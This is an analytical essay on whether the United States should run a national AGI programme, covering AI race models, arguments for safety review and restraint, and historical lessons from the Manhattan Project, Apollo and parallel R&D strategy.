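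A country may also not have to choose between AGI and practical applications. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Jack Shanahan criticised America's narrow focus on AGI and praised China's focus on applications. CSET replied that China was pursuing both. Many Chinese scientists see a factory robot as both a useful product and an experiment on the way to AGI.

### An Apollo programme with seven aims

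Chessen and Martell combine the arguments about methods and uses in one national programme, and they cite Ding. It has seven elements:

1. Spread AI through society with education, shared tools for each industry, and local advisers for small businesses, modelled on the offices that advise American farmers.
2. Build civilian applications with measurable benefits, such as personalised teaching and better health care.
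3. Fund technical approaches that companies neglect, partly so that China can't surprise the United States with one of them.
4. Pay for research on safety and security.
5. Create a national store of data, including data from robots and records of how experts solve problems.
6. Expand electricity supply, especially nuclear power.
7. Use diplomacy to keep competition with China from escalating.

They have two main objections to a secret military project. The first is that it would damage public trust. By their count, nuclear power has caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years, but its association with weapons made people afraid of it and slowed its growth. They expect a secret AI project to have a similar effect, and people who distrust AI won't adopt it. The second is that a contest in building power stations and data centres would suit China, which is very good at building both.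 The Freedom Frequency reports that China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, about ten times as much as the United States.

Chessen and Martell's use of Apollo is less convincing. They describe it as an open effort by the whole of society that supported education and produced technologies with many uses. But NASA's goal was the Moon landing, and the scholarships and spin-offs were mostly by-products. Their plan makes these by-products goals. Federal energy research in the decades after 1973, which had conflicting aims, is a closer precedent. They don't explain which of their seven goals should come first when money or electricity runs short.

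### Many developers

In a June 2026 essay for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Adam Thierer opposes government ownership of AI companies, including partial stakes. He sees markets as a way of finding out what works. Companies try different ideas, most of which fail, and nobody has to know in advance which will succeed. Under public ownership, officials would have to choose the companies, the technical solutions and the acceptable uses. He also expects officials to become protective of the companies they supervise, as happened at the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airline routes and prices. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter brought in during the late 1970s to fix the agency, decided that only abolishing it would help passengers.

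Thierer also worries about political control of information. The Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable Illinois plant open. A government with that kind of power over an AI company could pressure it to change what its models tell people. If there are several independent models, users can at least switch to another one.

Li (2025) makes a Chinese version of the argument in *America's Genesis Mission*. Li Yan directs a technology and cybersecurity institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state-affiliated research body in Beijing. He argues that the Manhattan Project could concentrate on a few specific problems in physics and engineering, whereas AI develops through constant changes in data, algorithms and computing. He takes China's progress without the best chips as a sign that good ideas can come from places a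 central planner would overlook. He also expects the Genesis Mission to face practical problems because President Trump has cut federal research funding and has limited time left in office, the power grid is ageing, and agencies, universities and companies may not want to share their data.

An official Chinese institute has an interest in discouraging Americans from a concentrated effort, but that doesn't make Li wrong. His criticism of central control applies better to Aschenbrenner's merged laboratory than to the Genesis Mission, which pools federal data, computers and laboratories for science and leaves the AI companies separate.

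Thierer and Hannas would give a government nearly opposite advice. Thierer trusts competition to produce variety, while Hannas and his colleagues blame commercial competition for the concentration on LLMs and want public money to correct it. Lu (2026), in *A Comparative Study of the Divergent Paths to Artificial General Intelligence*, agrees that reliance on a few large American companies risks lock-in, but adds that China's more coordinated approach has rising costs and no predictable date for a breakthrough. On methods, the evidence so far favours Hannas, since competition has given the United States several good LLMs but much less investment in other methods.

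The most serious objection to having many developers is that they may neglect safety to keep up with each other. They do use competition with China as an argument against regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this practice back to at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restrictions would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. This is evidence about lobbying and doesn't show how carefully the companies test their models.

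More developers also means more people who can release a dangerous model. Gibbons points out that the head of a frontier company can decide to do this alone. If each of six companies had an independent 5 per cent chance of releasing a model that does irreversible harm, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the risk grows with every developer unless competitors make each other more careful. Rivals can correct a bad product after its release, but they can't recall a model that anyone can download. A single state project would be safer in this respect if its own chance of a disastrous release stayed below 26 per cent, which depends on whether anyone inside the project could stop such a release.

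## The case for putting safety review before speed

Safety review takes time, and some researchers argue that a government that declares a race can't wait for it. Many of them add that racing is self-defeating, because a rival that expects the winner to dominate has good reason to steal the technology or attack before the race ends.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a developer who holds back a model for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious one. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he answered "I think so" (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. When Amodei called for slower development that September, more than 1,300 computer scientists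 signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools for slowing it (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*). A chief executive risks nothing by favouring a pause that depends on everyone else. Still, if these executives mean what they say, something other than recklessness is keeping them from slowing down.

### A model of a race

The best-known explanation comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI:

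1. Each team has a capability, c, which it can't change.
2. Each team picks a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
4. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, and the weaker team takes no precautions, so its score is 0.5. The stronger team can win only if its safety level is no higher than its lead of 0.1, so the chance of disaster is about 90 per cent. With a lead of 0.5, it could keep a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster would fall to 50 per cent.

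This example assumes that the weaker team thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues call this attitude enmity, e, and let it vary from 0 to 1. A safe AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − e to every other team, while a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the weaker team has to cut its own safety below s minus the lead, so overtaking is worth less than s minus the lead. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e). The weaker team therefore has no reason to overtake if s is no more than the lead divided by e. If enmity is 0.5, a leader that is 0.1 ahead can keep a safety level of 0.2, and a leader that is 0.5 ahead can take every precaution.

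The teams in these examples know each other's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows only its own capability, and when it doesn't know even that. They thought the last case came close to describing AI research in 2013, since nobody knew how hard the problem was. If every capability between 0 and 1 is equally likely, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

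| What each team knows | Enmity | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Its own capability | 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 0.5 | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 0.5 | 42% | 67% |

The pattern is more interesting than the percentages, which aren't forecasts because they depend on the arbitrary assumption that teams give up exactly one unit of capability for each unit of safety. Less enmity between teams helps in every case. More teams make things worse, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when more teams are racing.

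In the model, ignorance among developers is safest, which counts against calls for them to be open with each other. But this result depends heavily on the model's simplicity.

### What happens when rivals can react

Teams in the 2013 model choose their safety level once, so they can't slow down in response to a rival slowing down. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged this simplification, along with others such as equal enmity between all teams and exact knowledge of capabilities.

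*To regulate or not* (2019) models a development race over many rounds, in which careful developers pay an extra cost and move more slowly. In this model, the risk falls only on the developer who takes it, so the model is a poor guide to a catastrophe that everyone would share.

*Racing to Ruin* considers two firms that share the risk of disaster, each of which can stop for good at any time. If each sees immediately when the other stops, they will go only so far, because a firm that stops at that limit knows its rival will see this and stop too. If each learns of the other's decision only after a delay, or suspects that the other would never stop, both may continue until disaster is certain.

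*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models rival firms that can pause and restart development while safety research advances at a steady rate. The firms race when the risk is low but keep to a safe pace when it is high, even if no government requires it. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Secrecy makes the safe pace harder to sustain because a firm can build up a large lead before its rival responds.

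So information can reduce the danger if rivals have time to act on it. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* finds that it can also increase the danger, because states that learn about each other may discover that they are far apart in the race and relax, or that they are close and race harder. Outside reviewers can therefore check for danger and also assure each developer that the others have slowed down, a role the 2013 model did not include.

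Safety review may not achieve much without a limit on speed. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories racing through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Requiring each to devote a quarter of its computing to safety would reduce that chance to about 54 per cent. A common limit on research would lengthen the period from 18 months to 69 and reduce the chance to about 4 per cent. Gan concludes that September's White House accord, which provides for safety audits but no limit on speed, won't slow the race. The 18 months and the 75 per cent are guesses taken from another group's scenario, so the comparison between policies deserves more attention than the numbers.

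### Would merging the American developers help?

Armstrong and colleagues thought the most useful way to reduce the number of teams was to encourage them to merge. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that consolidation can help in some circumstances, and that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts effort from safety to speed. This seems to support a national project, but it leaves out how China would respond.

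A hypothetical example using the 2013 model shows the problem. Suppose two American companies have capabilities of 0.6 and 0.55, a Chinese competitor has 0.4, and enmity between all three is 1. The leader is only 0.05 ahead of the other American company, so its safety level is 0.05 and the chance of disaster is 95 per cent. If the American companies merge and pool their chips, raising their capability to 0.7, their lead grows to 0.3 and the chance of disaster falls to 70 per cent. But if the merger frightens China into a crash programme that reaches 0.68, the lead shrinks to 0.02 and the chance of disaster rises to 98 per cent.

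The merger would do more harm than good only if China got above 0.65, so a mild response wouldn't cancel the benefit. The benefit would be smaller if the American companies had less enmity towards each other than the two countries do, because the merger would then end only the less hostile race.

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, weighs these effects in more detail. Forethought thinks pooling computing power could widen the American lead and let the United States slow down later. But a single project might be bureaucratic and less inventive, and China might centralise its own work or blockade Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. The model weights would be better protected, but China would try harder to steal them. A merger would also lose some safety benefits of competition, such as companies examining each other's products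 and publishing safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

Forethought was very unsure whether a merger would be good overall, but tentatively guessed that it would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. A project with no Western competitor would have little reason to sell its best models to anyone else, and few outsiders would have the skill to expose misconduct. Forethought also put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, and acknowledged that someone who thinks the risk is much higher could accept the rest of its analysis and still prefer a merger. It thought that how well a government designs one project, or regulates several, matters more than how many there are.

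A bigger American lead could also make China less careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of volunteers repeatedly chose between safe development and faster, unsafe development, and those who fell behind chose the unsafe option more often. They risked only their own payoffs, so the experiment is weak evidence about governments. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models competition between states, is more reassuring about some lagging countries. In its model, a lagging country that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. But China would probably worry Americans most if it lagged while being both capable and very hostile, and this finding doesn't cover that case.

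### A project that invites sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a rival would be more likely to stop the American project by force than to try to outpace it. They imagine the Commission's Manhattan Project as a desert compound full of chips and top researchers, with the stated aim of dominating the world. The compound would be visible to satellites and within range of missiles. China would feel threatened whether the project succeeded or lost control of its AI, so it would have a reason to act.

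A rival state would also have many ways to sabotage the project. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation from spying to secret tampering with a training run, open cyberattacks on cooling and power, physical strikes on data centres and, finally, a wider conflict. Secret tampering might be enough, since training runs often go wrong anyway and the damage would look like a bug. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and saboteurs could attack it during construction. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the position of the major powers.

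They also say companies are already running several "AI Manhattan Projects". If so, it isn't obvious why a government project would provoke an attack when the private ones haven't. Presumably the difference is the declared aim, since a company selling a chatbot can plausibly say it wants customers. That would be a reason for the United States not to announce a race, whatever it builds. Harris and Harris think this distinction would disappear once a private company came close to superintelligence.

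Hendrycks and colleagues don't want a pause either. They expect a voluntary one to fail because armies want the capabilities that would trigger it, and nobody could verify compliance. They want the threat of sabotage to hold everyone back until the major powers can develop superintelligence slowly and under joint supervision, with a low tolerance for risk. Under this plan, safety review would come only after a standoff in which each side had to guess how close the other was to superintelligence.

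A state that guessed wrong might attack too early, risking war over a project that might have failed anyway, or wait until sabotage was no longer possible.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) try to refute the case for racing from its own premises. They accept, for the sake of argument, that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive.

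If Chinese spies can get into an American project, China keeps pace and the United States gains little. If they can't, China has a reason to attack before the project is finished. Even without a war, an AI that could defeat every army would threaten its makers too if they lost control of it. The AI could give a decisive advantage only by improving very fast, which is when control would be hardest. If the developers did keep control, a few officials would hold the same advantage over the rest of their own country, so an American victory could end the democracy the project was supposed to defend.

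Supporters of racing often describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects this description, partly because racing makes the other side more likely to race. Katzke and Futerman think the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as the other also holds back. In their illustration, a state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only the other side races. If the other side holds back with probability p, restraint has an expected value of 10p and racing has an expected value of 1 + p, so restraint is better if p is above 1/9.

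A state with these payoffs would need very little trust. But if mutual restraint were worth only 3, p would have to be above one half. If winning alone were worth more than mutual restraint, the state would race however much it trusted the other side. So the disagreement is largely about how bad winning would be. Aschenbrenner expects American institutions to cope with victory, and *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes him calling an international safety treaty "fanciful". Katzke and Futerman expect victory to be dangerous, so the states they describe have little to gain by cheating.

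Katzke and Futerman's argument doesn't apply to people who want AGI for economic growth or a modest military edge. Their case for inspection also needs work. They think inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from ordinary AI because the project would need enormous data centres, but Gan points out that a laboratory can use the same chips to serve customers, build stronger models or do safety research. Inspectors would have to know what the chips were doing, which is much harder than finding the data centres, and harder still if developers learn to spread a training run over many sites.

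### Racing against nobody

A government can also start a race by mistake. Daniel Ellsberg worked on nuclear war planning at the RAND Corporation in the late 1950s, when his colleagues believed that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. In *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), he wrote that this "missile gap" was as imaginary as the German bomb programme that the Manhattan Project's scientists had feared. If he is right, the United States twice hurried to build dangerous weapons to stay ahead of a competitor that wasn't racing.

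Historians largely support him on Germany. Mark Walker, who studied the German project, dates the turning point to early 1942, when the army decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and gave up control of the research. Tooze's history of the Nazi economy describes the shortages of labour and raw materials that hindered any such project. Holloway recounts that the Soviet effort was still small. But the fear was reasonable at the start, since German scientists had discovered fission, and Allied investigators did not find convincing evidence that there was no German bomb until late 1944. By then most of the American factories were running, and the project continued.

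The missile gap was a clearer mistake about numbers. American intelligence had predicted that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of missiles by the early 1960s. Ellsberg remembered the true count in 1961 as four, against about forty American ones. The intelligence estimate of September 1961 gave a range of 10 to 25 launchers, still far below the prediction. The false alarm better explains why the United States built so many missiles so quickly than why it started building them. President Eisenhower had already given long-range missiles top priority in 1955, and the Soviet Union did test one first, in August 1957.

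The error lasted partly because officials classified the corrected figures above top secret. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that an AI race will also encourage secrecy and make public debate about the risks harder. Governments also underestimate their rivals. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, years earlier than American officials expected. Better intelligence about China is therefore worth having whether Americans are overestimating or underestimating it. China is plainly developing advanced AI, but Americans need to know whether its government is hurrying towards superintelligence or mostly wants useful products.

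### When only one side is careful

People who want speed reply that a careful country would lose to a careless one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives them some support. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns, and warns that the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone.

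In the 2013 model, however, the reply holds only if the rival is careless by nature. Suppose the stronger of the teams with capabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 again raises its safety level, this time from 0.1 to 0.3. Its score falls to 0.3, so the weaker team can win with any safety level below 0.2. If the weaker team is careless by nature, it takes no precautions and disaster is certain. But if it was neglecting safety only to win, it can choose a safety level just under 0.2 and still win. The chance of disaster is then slightly over 80 per cent, compared with 90 per cent before. To show that American caution would make the world more dangerous, supporters of racing need evidence that China would be careless even without the pressure of a race.

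Biological weapons are a discouraging precedent for restraint without inspection. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972. The Soviet Union then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly because its leaders assumed that the Americans were cheating too, and the treaty provided no inspections that could have shown otherwise. American restraint did little good because the Soviets didn't believe in it. The United States suffered little from holding back, since biological weapons never gave the Soviet Union a decisive advantage. Superintelligence might give a rival that kind of advantage.

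Most advocates of caution don't want one country to stop alone. Katzke and Futerman want a verified agreement, and Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to keep competing in chips and military AI. Gan finds that when one laboratory slows to the safer pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, which supports a common rule. Aschenbrenner suggests that a country that is ahead could use part of its lead to work on safety. But Forethought worries that a government that has justified a project by the need to beat China would find it politically hard to pause, even with a comfortable lead.

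## How past programmes achieved their speed

Supporters of a national AI programme and people who fear one mostly agree that it would be fast, generalising from a few famous cases. The Manhattan Project tested a bomb 34 months after General Groves took charge in September 1942. Apollo landed people on the Moon eight years after President Kennedy called for a landing, and Operation Warp Speed had an authorised vaccine within seven months of its launch. All three had strong central direction, but they also had science that was nearly ready and far more money than most projects get, so it isn't obvious what made them fast.

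### Building factories before finishing the research

An atomic bomb depends on a chain reaction in which a neutron splits a heavy atom, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split further atoms. Two materials can sustain the reaction, uranium-235 and plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.72 per cent of natural uranium, and engineers have to separate it from the rest using a tiny difference in mass. Plutonium forms from ordinary uranium inside a reactor, and a chemical plant then extracts it.

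*The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) describes how the Manhattan Project's leaders coped with knowing so little. On 5 October 1942 Groves asked the scientists in Chicago how accurate their estimate of the material needed for one bomb was. He expected an error of 25 or 50 per cent, but they told him it was correct "within a factor of ten", so an estimate of 100 pounds could mean anything from 10 to 1,000. That range was too wide to decide how big a factory to build, and nobody could narrow it quickly.

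It was just as unclear what kind of factory to build. By 1941 scientists had identified seven ways of separating uranium-235, and in May 1942 the government was considering five ways of producing bomb material, including plutonium. James Conant, a chemist and the project's main scientific adviser, thought all five looked equally promising but that some might take six months or a year longer than others. He warned that dropping any of them at that stage could mean unknowingly choosing a slower method.

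The rankings turned out to be unreliable. Scherer's *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2011) reports that the favourites in December 1941 were gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through a porous barrier, and the centrifuge, which spins it. Gaseous diffusion eventually worked, but the centrifuge didn't, and the project cancelled its production plant in November 1942. The centrifuge later became the preferred method of poorer countries. Pursuing all five methods was expensive, as each was expected to cost about $100 million. Groves's rule was that if one method was good and another promising, the project should build both, because time mattered more than money.

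The project also relied on doing research, design and construction at the same time. In November 1942, a month before the physicist Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction, its leaders decided to skip the pilot stage and go straight from research to full-scale production. At Hanford, DuPont designed and built the plutonium works while its engineers were still inventing the components and scientists were still working out the theory. When construction began, chemists in Chicago were studying twelve ways of extracting the plutonium.

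Building a factory before the research is finished makes unfavourable results more expensive, because the programme may learn that it needed a different factory only after it has built one.

### The crisis of 1944

In the spring of 1944, none of the Manhattan Project's plants was enriching uranium well enough, and the project had missed all its original delivery dates. The Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bombs, was still waiting for material to test.

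The Manhattan Project's main bomb design was the "gun", which fires one piece of bomb material into another. It was close to ordinary artillery, and the scientists expected it to work with either uranium or plutonium. They concentrated on a plutonium gun, since a uranium version would then need only minor changes. But plutonium atoms sometimes split on their own, releasing stray neutrons. If this happens too often, the chain reaction starts before the two pieces meet, and the bomb produces only a weak explosion.

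In April 1944 Los Alamos received its first plutonium from a reactor. Its atoms split spontaneously five times as often as those in earlier samples, which had come from a particle accelerator. Further tests confirmed the result, and by July Groves and Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, knew that the plutonium gun would not work. The project now had no workable design for a plutonium bomb and too little uranium for the gun design.

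Oppenheimer had kept a small group working on a second design from the beginning. This was implosion, in which explosives surround a plutonium core and crush it inwards. He reorganised the whole laboratory around implosion in two weeks. Because the measurements were new and might be wrong, he stopped the plutonium gun work in a way that would let the laboratory resume it within the next month and lose no more than a month.

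Implosion was much harder than the gun design because the core had to collapse symmetrically, which nobody had done before. The laboratory worked on the physics, shaped explosives, detonators and neutron source at the same time, often trying several approaches to each. It probably froze the design on 28 February 1945. The test on 16 July, which Groves had approved reluctantly because of the cost, released as much energy as about 20,000 tons of TNT.

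Uranium enrichment recovered with the help of thermal diffusion, a method Philip Abelson had been developing for the Navy. The Manhattan Project had rejected it at the start as less promising. In June 1944 Oppenheimer suggested using it only for a first, slight enrichment and feeding the slightly enriched uranium into the other plants. Groves hired a contractor and gave it 90 days to build 21 copies of Abelson's experimental plant. By April 1945 the three competing methods had become one production line, and it was clear that the best sequence was thermal diffusion, then gaseous diffusion, then electromagnetic separation.

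The Manhattan Project's uranium enrichment methods could be combined because they all slightly increased the share of uranium-235, so one plant's output could be another's input. The uranium and plutonium bombs could not be combined in this way, and the project had to pursue both to the end. Groves and Oppenheimer also moved people from one approach to another, combined approaches and added a new one halfway through. Lenfle uses the case to correct the usual picture of parallel approaches as a horse race in which managers only wait and then choose the winner.

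The Navy's work on thermal diffusion complicates the case for the Manhattan Project as a model of concentrated effort. Groves could add the method in 1944 because the Navy, which was outside his authority, had kept working on it. If the government had put all uranium research under the project in 1942 and closed whatever the project rejected, thermal diffusion might not have been ready when he needed it.

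The Manhattan Project pursued both uranium and plutonium, though either route alone would probably have produced a bomb by August 1945. The plutonium test and the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima were only three weeks apart. In hindsight the second route was insurance, but in July 1944 both routes were in trouble and nobody could have said which to give up.

### Priority ratings and central authority

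The wartime government ranked factory orders much as the modern DX system does, because American factories had more orders than they could fill. The Manhattan Project didn't quite have top priority, though people often say it did. *General Priorities Program*, a volume of the project's official history, gives the project's overall rating as AA-3 in July 1942, AA-2X in March 1943 and AA-1 only in July 1944. Officials kept the rating level with other war construction so that the project wouldn't attract attention. The project could still move quickly because it was allowed to give individual orders the higher AAA rating when necessary.

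In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *James B. Conant's Interview*, Conant calls getting the AAA rating one of the project's turning points. *Groves takes command* recounts that the head of the War Production Board first refused Groves the highest rating, but gave in when Groves threatened to tell the president that the project would have to be cancelled because the board wouldn't support it. According to OSTI, the Energy Department's scientific information office, Groves secured a better rating and the Tennessee site for the uranium plants within two days. The better rating was presumably the power to use the AAA rating, since the project's overall rating didn't rise until the following March.

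This arrangement was probably more useful than giving every order the top rating. A project that can put any one order first can get whichever supplies are holding up its work. If all its orders have the highest rating, suppliers can't tell which ones are urgent, and the project takes materials it doesn't yet need away from other users.

Central authority sped up decisions. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Conant & the Bomb* describes indecision before Groves took over, when a high-level committee and a new research office were slow to agree on who was responsible for what. From September 1942, a small committee set policy and Groves ran the Manhattan Project. Lenfle considers powerful central management indispensable because someone had to track all the approaches and be able to stop, combine or expand them.

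Oppenheimer, not Groves, thought of the solution to the uranium problem, because he was one of the few people who knew about all the approaches. He also held a weekly meeting at Los Alamos where all the scientific staff could share information. Groves accepted the meeting mainly because it was good for morale. The Manhattan Project combined strict control over money and sites with a good deal of open argument among scientists.

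A lack of central direction seems to have held back the Axis atomic programmes. According to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project 2010*, the German government had little success in forming a coherent strategy, and Japan's programme could not remain a high priority as shortages worsened. But both countries were also short of materials and industrial capacity, so better management might not have changed the result.

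The Soviet project makes a better comparison because it was strongly directed. Its scientists knew from Hiroshima that a bomb was possible, and spies had supplied a description of the American plutonium design. It still took four years from Stalin's decree to test a bomb, longer than Groves had needed. Neither Stalin's orders nor the stolen design could make up for the war-damaged country's shortage of uranium.

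Later American governments kept the powerful project director but changed the role. In *Lost Roots*, Lenfle and Loch trace the change to Robert McNamara's Defense Department in the 1960s, which wanted the mission and the system defined at the outset, followed by a series of approved stages. This became standard practice in project management, whose practitioners count the Manhattan Project among the field's origins. Under those rules, Groves could hardly have started building at Hanford when he did.

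### Why several routes can be quicker, and even cheaper

In the 1950s, economists at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advised the US Air Force, thought the Air Force was trying to specify whole weapons before it knew enough to do so. Two of them, Burton Klein and William Meckling, argued in *Application of Operations Research to Development Decisions* that a developer should begin with a wide range of possible products and narrow the choice as work proceeds.

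Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, turned this into a model. Scherer later went through a version of Nelson's example, in which the Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft:

1. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test.
2. A prototype has a 40 per cent chance of being good, in which case finishing the aircraft takes another $50 million and 20 months.
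3. Otherwise it is poor, and finishing it takes another $100 million and 50 months.
4. The Air Force develops a good prototype if it has one and a poor one if it doesn't.

With one prototype, the expected cost is 10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100, or $90 million. With two, the chance that both are poor is 36 per cent, and the expected cost is 20 + 0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 100, or $88 million. Building the second aircraft lowers the expected cost, even though the Air Force will probably discard it, because it makes an expensive later stage less likely. The last column below adds Nelson's assumed cost of delay, $1 million for each month the Air Force has to wait.

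| Prototypes | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| Five at once | $103.9 million | 42.3 months | $146.2 million |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | $146.1 million |

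The bottom row shows Scherer's correction. Nelson compared building several prototypes at once with building only one, but the Air Force could also build one, test it, and build another only if the first was poor. This plan is the cheapest and slowest. Building three at once costs $10.4 million more and saves 19 months, so it is worthwhile only if finishing a month sooner is worth more than about $540,000. The number of routes to pursue therefore depends on how much a government would pay to finish sooner. In 1942 the American government would have paid almost anything.

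Nelson thought parallel approaches made most sense when a project needs a large technical advance, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. RAND's longer summary of *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* says it may sometimes be worth fully developing several systems before choosing one. The Manhattan Project, which Nelson used as an illustration, went further and kept its alternatives through the construction of full-scale factories costing hundreds of millions of dollars each, which only extreme urgency could justify.

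Each extra route adds less to the chance of success than the one before. Suppose each route has a 30 per cent chance of meeting the deadline, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n routes succeeds is then 1 − 0.7ⁿ. Now suppose all the routes also depend on one premise, such as a theory about how the device will behave, that has a 20 per cent chance of being false. Every route fails if the premise is false, so the overall chance of success falls to 0.8 × (1 − 0.7ⁿ).

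| Number of routes | Independent routes | Routes that share the premise |
|---|---|---|
| One | 30% | 24% |
| Two | 51% | 41% |
| Three | 66% | 53% |
| Five | 83% | 67% |
| No limit | Approaches 100% | Approaches 80% |

The second independent route adds 21 percentage points to the chance of success, and the fifth adds only 7. This fits the RAND finding, which Lenfle cites, that the benefit of another route falls quickly after three or four. When the routes share a premise, the chance of success can't exceed 80 per cent, however many routes there are.

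The variety of routes then matters more than their number. If a project has five routes that share the premise, adding a sixth of the same kind raises its chance of success from 67 to 71 per cent. Adding one that doesn't need the premise, but has the same 30 per cent chance of working, raises it to 77 per cent. A manager who counts routes without asking what they have in common will overestimate the project's chance of success. Scherer warns that a single organisation is especially likely to make this mistake, because it may favour the same broad approach in everything it tries.

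Parallel routes also have to produce information that managers can use. *Selectionism and Learning in Projects with Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty* models projects in which nobody knows all the factors that matter. If the team can't test its ideas in realistic conditions, learning by trial and error works better than running several attempts and choosing the best. Extra attempts may even become less worthwhile as a project grows more complicated, since each reveals less. These results are theoretical, and there is little systematic evidence on when real projects should apply them. In *Exploring Parallel Development in the Context of Agile Acquisition*, Drezner and Simpson (2017) still listed the question of when parallel development is appropriate as a subject for future research at RAND.

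### Apollo chose one route in 1962

Apollo took the opposite approach to the Manhattan Project on its largest technical choice. NASA had three main ways of reaching the Moon. It could launch one enormous rocket and land the whole spacecraft, assemble a spacecraft in Earth orbit from several launches, or send a spacecraft into orbit around the Moon and land only a small part of it. The last method, lunar orbit rendezvous, needed only one Saturn V, but the lander would have to find and dock with the main craft a quarter of a million miles from help, and nobody had yet docked two spacecraft.

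NASA spent about a year on paper studies of how to reach the Moon. In July 1962 it chose lunar orbit rendezvous, which required two spacecraft to dock, against the advice of the president's science adviser. By the end of the year it had hired a company to build the lander. The first docking in space came more than three years later, in March 1966.

Apollo's approach was close to Nelson's recommendation to compare alternatives while they are cheap and then choose. Continuing with two landing methods would have meant designing two sets of spacecraft and perhaps two giant rockets. Engineers could also work out much in advance, because they understood the physics of spaceflight far better than Groves's scientists had understood plutonium. *When Project Management Meets Design Theory* makes a similar distinction between the Manhattan Project, which explored several solutions at once, and Polaris,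 the Navy's submarine missile programme, which focused on controlling the design process.

Programmes that chose a single route still faced uncertainty within it. The Saturn V's main engines tended to destroy themselves when the burning fuel began to oscillate. Engineers set off small bombs inside running engines to provoke the oscillations, changed the design and tried again. They solved the problem after about 2,000 full-scale tests.

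By late 1963 Apollo was falling behind, and an internal review put the chance of a landing before 1970 at about one in ten. George Mueller, the new head of human spaceflight, responded with "all-up" testing. Wernher von Braun's rocket engineers normally tested the first stage with dummy stages on top, then added working upper stages on later flights. Mueller ordered them to fly the rocket with all stages working from the first launch.

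All-up testing tests everything at once, so engineers can skip several flights if an early one succeeds, but they have more possible causes to investigate if it fails. The first Saturn V flew almost perfectly in November 1967. On the second flight, two second-stage engines shut down early and the third stage failed to restart. NASA fixed the faults on the ground and put astronauts on the third flight, which went around the Moon in December 1968. The sixth flight carried the crew that made the first Moon landing.

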